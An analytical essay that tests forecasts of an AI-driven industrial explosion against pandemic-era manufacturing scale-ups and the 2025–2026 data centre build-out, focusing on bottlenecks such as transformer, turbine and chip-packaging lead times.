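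Even if one firm is five times as fast as another, the next fivefold gain is harder. Suppose a slow firm takes 60 months to finish a project, including six months of physical work that nobody can shorten. A firm that finishes in 12 months has cut the other 54 months to six. If an AI then does those six months of work five times as fast, the whole project takes a little over seven months, which is only 1.7 times as fast as the better firm.

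Kokotajlo concludes that the world could be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. *AI 2027* projects only 12 million robots a year after the same interval. Going from 10,000 to a billion in a year means doubling output every three weeks, less time than Shaoyang needed to deliver its first line. Converting many factories at once would help, but by Denain and Rivière's figures, all the world's car factories could make only about 80 million humanoids a year. A billion would therefore require new methods of production as well as better management. Kokotajlo takes such methods seriously, including molecular-scale machines, but evidence from the pandemic can't show whether a superintelligence would invent them.

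### A tenfold gain from directing people

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold even before robots can do physical work. In this first phase, AI systems would watch workers through phones or other sensors, tell each one what to do and coordinate whole factories. They multiply three factors to get 12, then round down.

| Factor | Increase | Evidence offered |
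|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move into physical work |

The first factor assumes that nearly everyone could match the best workers. Forethought's figures are for workers three standard deviations above average, or about one in 740 if ability follows a normal distribution. Instructions can pass on these workers' methods, but probably not their strength, dexterity or years of practice. In call centres, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 per cent. Machines also set the pace in many factories, so a mask line that makes 50,000 masks a day won't make 100,000 just because its operator is twice as good.

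The second factor depends partly on whether a poorly run firm improves when told how. Emergent's case suggests that it may not, since the company started making vaccine before finishing the corrections its customers had asked for. An AI watching through cameras might have caught workers mishandling the waste, which an auditor's list couldn't do, but managers would still have had to let it stop production.

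The ventilator maker Vyaire is a better case for Forethought, because it tripled its output by adding shifts and making better use of its Californian plant. But extra shifts need extra workers, so multiplying this gain by another factor of two for more workers would count part of it twice. Differences between firms also reflect their equipment, which advice doesn't change. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by using a less extreme standard for firms than for workers.

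The third factor also soon reaches a limit. A factory that runs its machines 100 hours a week could raise output by at most 68 per cent by running them around the clock, because a week has 168 hours. Most steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night. One reader of the forecast made this point and thought that output could not rise tenfold if factories kept making the same goods, but that its value could if they switched to making robots.

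A gain of three- or fourfold therefore seems easier to defend than tenfold. That would still be enormous, but it would happen only once, and further growth would need more machines. Davidson and Hadshar assume a smaller effect when they estimate how fast robots could multiply. They consider a sixfold cut in the doubling time "aggressive" because new factories are hard to build quickly, and use two- to fourfold instead. The estimate could also be too low in some places. Another reader pointed out that workers in poor countries are much further behind the best than American workers are, and Forethought accepted this in its reply.

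Timothy B. Lee doubts that robots will replace people soon, but he accepts the basic idea of AI-directed labour. In a debate with Cotra, he discusses a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI gives them instructions. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything cheaply. He guesses that it would take tens of millions of people, because somebody has to be at each mine and each telephone pole, and he hopes that they wouldn't put up with it.

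### What intelligence can't speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. He expects very fast progress, but he thinks other factors can limit what intelligence achieves, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five such limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

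He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments. He therefore thinks AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could bring 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and many must be done in sequence.

The same reasoning applies to getting a new factory to work. Suppose people need six rounds of trial and correction, and an AI needs only two. The AI saves four days if each round takes a day, as it might with a mask machine that jams, and a year if each round takes three months, as it does with chips. Better judgement therefore saves the most time where each round is slowest, although the two remaining rounds for chips still take six months.

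Readers of Forethought's note disagreed about how much difference this could make. One argued that a superintelligence would often get things right at the first attempt, just as modern engineers can build a rope bridge without the many failures earlier builders would have needed. Forethought replied that an AI might learn ten times as much from each robot it made, but that this would be a one-time gain, after which costs would fall at the usual rate. Later in the reply, Forethought acknowledged that better methods of learning could make the gain very large.

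Amodei also notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months during the pandemic, and argues that they should have done so in about two. Faster thinking alone could not have achieved that, because the interval between doses and the safety follow-up in Pfizer's large trial took 82 days, not counting recruitment or the earlier trials. Regulators would have had to accept less evidence, a decision about risk that might have been right with so many people dying.

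Other writers think human institutions matter more than Amodei allows. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of his essay but expects slower progress because of institutional and legal constraints. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) expects AI to transform society, but with human and organisational change affecting the pace more than what AI can do. It uses Amodei's essay as an example of the view that superintelligence will sweep such obstacles aside, which is a little unfair because much of the essay is about limits.

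Kapoor and colleagues don't treat bottlenecks as permanent, though. If AI finds drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, the researchers want to know how to speed up the trials, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers. During the pandemic, regulators sped up vaccine trials by letting companies overlap the phases.

The pandemic record suggests that organisations change quickly when one body can make the change and slowly when many have to agree. The American respirator laboratory cut its queue within weeks. DemeTech's spare N95s went unsold for much longer because no single buyer could decide for all hospitals. Ordinary firms have also been slow to benefit from AI. In a survey of about 6,000 executives published in February 2026, more than 80 per cent reported no change in productivity over the previous three years. But the survey concerns people using AI as a tool, and a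 company run by AI systems from the start might have fewer habits to change.

Lee's main doubts about replacing people with robots are that robots' hands are still clumsy and that the machines may wear out quickly and cost too much to repair. He also points to tacit knowledge, meaning skills that nobody has written down. If everybody who works in the chip industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of workers who knew which settings a particular machine needs would be gone. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn it from textbooks and experiments.

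Both can find support in the mask industry. New producers of filter fabric often failed to reach N95 quality even with the right kind of machine, which favours Lee. But BYD, which had never made a mask, had its own mask machines running within weeks. An AI would probably do well where tests quickly show whether something works, and need more time where they don't. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) concluded from a benchmark in which AI systems repeatedly play a complex board game that they struggle to learn from experience. Developers have released stronger models since then, so this weakness may not last.

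### AI in physical work in 2026

Robots controlled by AI have begun to do simple jobs on working production lines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the model's trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot took metal brackets from mixed bins and placed them in a container in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

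Google DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts or the speed of the line. If the line needed one bracket a minute, a 4 per cent failure rate would require someone to step in about every 25 minutes. One person could look after several robots, which could save a lot of labour, but the factory would still need people.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) surveyed what robots could do in February. Warehouse robots were already picking thousands of kinds of item reliably, but most assembly work was still in the laboratory, and no robot had come close to putting together a piece of flat-pack furniture. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Long hours only partly make up for this, since a robot that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does less than seven hours' worth of human work. The larger problem was that few robots had shown they could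 move to a new task without more training, as they would need to in a factory that keeps changing its products.

Even so, robots had already done better than some specialists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of difficult household tasks says he "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do. He had assumed that turning a key would require a sense of touch, but a company trained a robot to do it from video demonstrations.

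General AI models are also getting better at supervising robots. Anthropic tested language models that monitor the software controlling a robot arm and step in when they expect an action to fail. Even the best supervisors made results slightly worse on tasks the software could already do, but the strongest models helped on tasks it couldn't do alone. This is some evidence that better thinking can make up for clumsy robots, as Kokotajlo expects.

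Scientific research is an early example of AI speeding up only part of a process. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. Nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI was helping less in the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery.

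The way scientists use AI explains part of the growing backlog of untested ideas. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Nearly all the scientists in their survey still expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. A backlog is likely to grow when ideas become easier to find but not easier to test. AI can still help as it grows, because researchers can now choose the best of more ideas.

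### How far the pandemic comparison transfers

Some features of the pandemic made production slower than it would be in an AI boom. Lockdowns closed suppliers' factories, and cargo flights were scarce. Many firms didn't invest because they expected demand to disappear, whereas a robot that can do a worker's job should have buyers for years. Medical standards that would not apply to robots also caused delays. Two thirds of the 269 days between Pfizer's partnership with BioNTech and the authorisation of their vaccine involved waiting to see how volunteers responded to it. Robot production would have no similar wait, except perhaps for wear tests.

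Other features of these projects also made production faster. Masks are simple, and even a ventilator has only about 700 parts. GM and Penlon started from existing designs, and regulators waived rules that would have delayed new suppliers. Most of the projects were also tiny compared with the industries that supplied them. A boom that reached *AI 2027*'s numbers would need many of the same parts and machines at once, and the robots it needed might not yet have a design proven in factories.

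These differences don't cancel out neatly, because they affect different delays. Forecasters would be too pessimistic if they assumed that a robot boom would face the same reluctance to invest and the same time spent on medical trials. GM took a month from first contact to first delivery, and expecting the same speed for robots could be too optimistic if the robot's design was still changing.

Of the delays seen during COVID-19, the waits for specialised machines would probably carry over best to a robot boom. Reicofil was turning customers away, so weak demand did not cause its queue, and medical rules had little effect on how long it took to drill a die. A wait of three and a half months may even be optimistic for a robot boom, since gearbox makers would be ordering on a much larger scale. An AI could shorten the wait by ordering early, designing a machine that is easier to make or running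 the toolmaker's workshop through the night. If the workshop already ran through the night, it would need more machine tools, which someone would have to build first.

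## The data centre build-out as a second test

Demand for masks fell within about a year, so the pandemic couldn't show how far the makers of specialised machines would have expanded if orders had kept coming. AI data centre construction in 2025 and 2026 is a better test because buyers expect demand to last for years, no medical regulator has to approve the product, and money has been plentiful. RSM's *No end in sight* (2026) reports that capital spending by the five leading cloud companies has reached $379 billion a year and that their suppliers have record backlogs.

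Unlike under full automation, people still build the data centres. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* counts 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers in the United States, and expects higher pay to attract enough of them for the next few years, so labour is probably not the main limit. A more important difference is that data centres don't make transformers or build other data centres. The boom tests how suppliers respond to a large and lasting rise in orders, but not how fast an economy could grow by reinvesting its own output.

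### How fast capacity has grown

The computing power of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023, but close to the growth in American fighter plane production during the Second World War.

Some of this growth comes from better chips and needs no extra construction. The usual unit of computing power is one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. In Binder's model, a server with eight H100s draws about 12 kilowatts, or 1.5 per chip. Epoch AI (2026) expects Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, to have the computing power of 1.8 million H100s and use 1,531 megawatts, or 0.84 kilowatts per H100 of computing power. If that improvement took three years, the electricity needed by new chips has been doubling about once a year. Binder calculates a similar rate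 for a whole automated economy, but AI is a single industry that can draw on all the others.

Individual sites have also gone up quickly. The AI company xAI completed the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI puts the typical time at one to two years, and up to three for very large sites. xAI used a former appliance factory, much as GM made its ventilators in an idle plant, so the 122 days don't include constructing the building. Since then, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI dates Colossus's first 100,000 H100s to September 2024 and the next 100,000 to February 2025. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed 300,000 that June.

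Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that New Carlisle was also the largest site in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, compared with 946 at Colossus 2 and 824 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

These numbers make it possible to check some earlier schedules:

- The developer of the Abilene site planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began. With cooling included, 824 megawatts of computing equipment needs about 1.0 to 1.15 gigawatts, so the project is nearly on time.
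- Epoch AI once expected Meta's Hyperion site to pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects 1.6 gigawatts in 2028.
- Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that Colossus 2 would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. The 946 megawatts it had in November would be enough for about 1.1 million, and completion has moved to 2027.

The shortages described below have therefore not stopped the largest projects, and one of the three is running well ahead of the earlier forecast.

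### What is in short supply

Slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting data centre growth, according to Asianet Newsable's report on the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026. AI chips keep their data in stacks of fast memory, and packaging is the step that joins this memory to the processor. The processor can't be used without both, just as a ventilator can't be used without its screen.

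People disagree about which shortage matters most. Counting Atoms (2026), a March essay, puts electrical equipment on the critical path, rather than chips, construction or permits. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought chips, rather than money or energy, could plausibly become a serious bottleneck soon. A power shortage should leave firms with chips in storage, while a chip shortage should leave them with empty halls that already have power. Chip sales alone can't settle this, because they could keep rising for a while even if firms had nowhere to run some of the chips.

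Lead times are easier to find for power equipment. A large data centre needs transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, to use power from the grid. Before the pandemic, buyers waited 30 to 60 weeks for one, according to Power Magazine. The table compares this with more recent figures. The 2025 averages come from *Mind the gap*, a survey by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie. The March 2026 figure is from the manufacturer Hitachi Energy, in Nikkei Asia's *US energy demand surges on data centers, factories, renewables and EV charging* (2026). The four-year figure is from PwC analysts cited in pv magazine (2026). Simple Thread's *The Equipment Doesn’t Wait for the Approval*, a company newsletter, covers substation transformers and gas turbines.

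| Equipment | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Before the pandemic | 30 to 60 weeks |
| Power transformers, average | Spring 2025 | 128 weeks |
| Switchgear, average | Spring 2025 | 44 weeks |
| Large power transformers | March 2026 | More than 30 months |
| Highest-capacity transformers | May 2026 | Up to 4 years |
| Substation transformers | 2026 | More than 160 weeks |
| Gas turbines | 2026 | Delivery between 2028 and 2030 |

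The lead time for power transformers did fall in spring 2025, to 128 weeks from 138 the quarter before. But substation transformers, which took about 140 weeks in 2023, now take more than 160. GE Vernova, a large turbine maker, had a backlog of 100 gigawatts in early 2026, which would take five years to clear at 20 gigawatts a year.

### Why a three-month product takes years to arrive

Binder estimates that a large transformer takes 13 weeks to make. If the buyer waits 128 weeks, the order spends the other 115 in the queue. A factory that finishes two transformers a week would have about 230 orders ahead of a new one.

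Halving the build time would save this buyer only six or seven weeks, unless it also let the factory finish more transformers each week. Doubling the factory's output would save more than a year. But if the factory raised its output by only a quarter while customers kept ordering two transformers a week, the backlog would shrink by 26 a year and take almost nine years to clear.

However, a long queue does not in itself slow growth. The factory delivers two transformers a week whether the next customer has to wait a month or two years, and a customer who orders early enough still gets one on time. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that some buyers have coped better with the shortage by committing to purchases years ahead. They give the manufacturer a rough specification and settle the details 16 weeks before production starts. Ordering early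 can help a buyer a great deal, but it does not by itself increase the number of transformers that factories make.

### Was Binder right to leave out the backlog?

Binder excludes time spent in queues from his growth rate, which makes sense once suppliers have expanded. Until then, the economy can't install more transformers than existing factories make, so the model would need a separate limit on how fast suppliers can expand.

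Recent experience suggests that this limit could be quite low. American demand for power transformers rose by 116 per cent between 2019 and 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), and demand for the type that connects generators to the grid rose by 274 per cent. Supply fell short even though these increases work out to only about 14 and 25 per cent a year.

The next table shows what happens if transformer makers can expand by 25 per cent a year, either for three years or indefinitely. Annual output today is set to 1.

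| Growth of transformer output | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 8 | 1,024 |
| 25 per cent a year for three years, then doubles every year | 2 | 250 |
| 25 per cent a year throughout | 2 | 9 |

In the second case, slow suppliers delay the economy by about two years, and growth then continues as Binder expects. In the third, they prevent an industrial explosion unless engineers find a way to use far fewer transformers. His decision to leave out backlogs is therefore reasonable only if suppliers eventually expand much faster than they have so far.

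Binder's estimate of four to five years for the first doubling of energy output allows for a slow start, but it still requires a lot of new equipment. If today's factories make enough transformers each year for 4 per cent of the existing grid, then to build a second grid in four years, average production would have to be enough for 25 per cent a year, more than six times as much.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder acknowledges that investors may take time to redirect their money and that early construction may be slower than he assumes. He also expects the economy to have already shifted towards making more capital goods by the time full automation arrives, which would help. New transformer factories built for the data centre boom would be an example of this shift.

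### What the suppliers have done

Transformer makers are expanding, but cautiously. Hitachi Energy, the largest, is investing $457 million in a new factory in Virginia and in extensions to existing American plants. It plans to invest $6 billion in total by 2027, according to S&P Global. Siemens Energy expects to start making large transformers in North Carolina in 2027. But Hitachi Energy's chief executive adds capacity only where the company has orders for the output. The industry cut capacity in an earlier slump, and its managers don't want to be left with stranded investments.

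Little of this investment has produced transformers yet. The blogger roblh writes in *The Trouble with Transformers* (2026) that no new American supply had come online by 2026, although transformer prices had risen about fourfold since the 2000s. This claim may overlook small extensions to existing plants, but it fits Hitachi Energy's statement in March that the United States still could not make enough transformers.

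Machinery makers in general show the same pattern. Quality Magazine reports that American machinery orders, adjusted for inflation, rose from $37.1 billion in January 2025 to $45.3 billion in March 2026. Shipments rose only to $41.5 billion, a 12 per cent increase in 14 months, and at that pace would double in about seven years. These figures cover many kinds of machine that nobody needs urgently, so they are weak evidence of how fast production could expand. But they show that a boom in one part of the economy hasn't yet led machine makers as a whole to expand nearly as fast as Binder's model requires.

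A transformer factory costs so little compared with a large data centre that its cost is not the obstacle. Epoch AI puts the cost of Colossus 2 at $58 billion, enough for more than 120 investments the size of Hitachi Energy's in Virginia. Cost was not the obstacle for vaccine production lines either. However, the US government guaranteed orders for vaccines, whereas a transformer maker that expands to meet AI demand bears much of the risk itself.

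That risk is real, because the boom depends on revenue that AI companies don't have yet. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about $100 billion of capital spending in 2025, five times their revenue. By mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was about to overtake the cash from their operations. Buyers expect demand to last, but their suppliers are less sure, and this doubt causes some of the slow expansion. That makes the boom a less clean test of physical limits. A cloud company could remove much of the doubt by guaranteeing ten years of orders.

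Even with guaranteed orders, new transformer factories would need materials. Power Magazine reported that the special steel in transformer cores had almost doubled in price since the pandemic. If steel makers can't expand too, building more transformer factories will only shift the shortage from transformers to steel.

### Getting around the grid

Developers who can't get a grid connection in time can generate their own electricity. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 announced projects of over 100 megawatts and finds that developers of the largest proposed campuses intend to build and run power systems entirely off the grid. Others plan to use the grid and generate a smaller amount of power on site.

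AI companies can afford to pay a lot for on-site power. Binder assumes that electricity costs a data centre operator 3.8 per cent of its revenue. If on-site power cost three times as much as grid power, the extra expense would be 7.6 per cent of revenue, while waiting a year for a grid connection would cost the whole year's revenue. Few other industries could make the same choice. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs $750 at $50 per megawatt-hour. Tripling the price would add $1,500 per tonne, a large part of what the metal sells for. An automated economy would need a great deal of metal, so it couldn't rely on expensive electricity to the same extent.

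Buyers who turn to on-site generation also join another queue, this time for turbines. Simple Thread reports orders for 110 gigawatts of gas turbines, compared with manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts worldwide. If they draw 30 gigawatts and that figure doubles every year, AI would need 30 gigawatts of new supply in the first year, 60 in the second and 120 in the third. Supplying all of it from gas would take nearly all of the world's turbine manufacturing capacity in the second year and about twice that capacity in the third.

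Smaller turbines and piston engines come from other production lines, so using them adds to the total supply. xAI ran the first Colossus partly on trailer-mounted turbines while it waited for more grid power. These turbines are quick to install but generally burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a large modern power station. In Memphis, they also led to a dispute over air pollution. If many developers did the same, they would soon have to queue for small turbines too.

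Another option is to build where power is available. This works well for data centres because they can send their results anywhere over fibre-optic cables, whereas a steelworks has to ship its steel. But the best places fill up. The International Energy Agency finds that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now support.

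Cooling equipment is also scarce. Counting Atoms says that orders for cooling systems are arriving three times as fast as manufacturers can fill them. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI expects permanent cooling for about 1,390 of the planned 1,531 megawatts, and thinks mobile coolers could handle the rest. Temporary equipment can easily fill a 9 per cent gap at one site, but would be much harder to find for every site at once.

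### The same pattern as in the pandemic, but slower

For both masks and data centres, firms could set up the final stage of production within weeks or months, but then had to wait for equipment that only a few specialists made. However, the shortages lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Product | Scarce inputs | How long the shortage lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Masks in China | Filter fabric and the machines that make it | About four months |
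| mRNA vaccines | Filters, reactor bags and special lipids | About a year |
| Cars | Older types of computer chip | Two to three years |
| AI data centres | Transformers, turbines, memory and packaging | About six years so far for transformers |

Transformer output needed to grow by a much smaller percentage than mask or vaccine output did, yet the shortage has lasted longer. This is probably due in part to size. Vaccine makers needed only a few tonnes of lipids, but a single large transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes, so the industry can't meet demand with a handful of new production lines. Transformer makers also hesitated to invest, as chip makers did in 2021. In both cases the product was already in wide use, and factories had little spare capacity when demand rose. Much of the equipment in an industrial explosion would share these features, so transformers and chips are better guides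 to it than masks are.

Data centres have kept growing fast during a shortage of power equipment because they are still a small part of the market for it and can pay more than most other buyers. According to pv magazine, the lack of transformers is becoming the main bottleneck for modernising the grid and connecting renewable energy, which suggests that some of the delays fall on other customers. If robot makers, steelworks, mines and power stations all tried to double their output in the same year, they would be bidding for the same transformers, and paying more would only change which of them had to wait.
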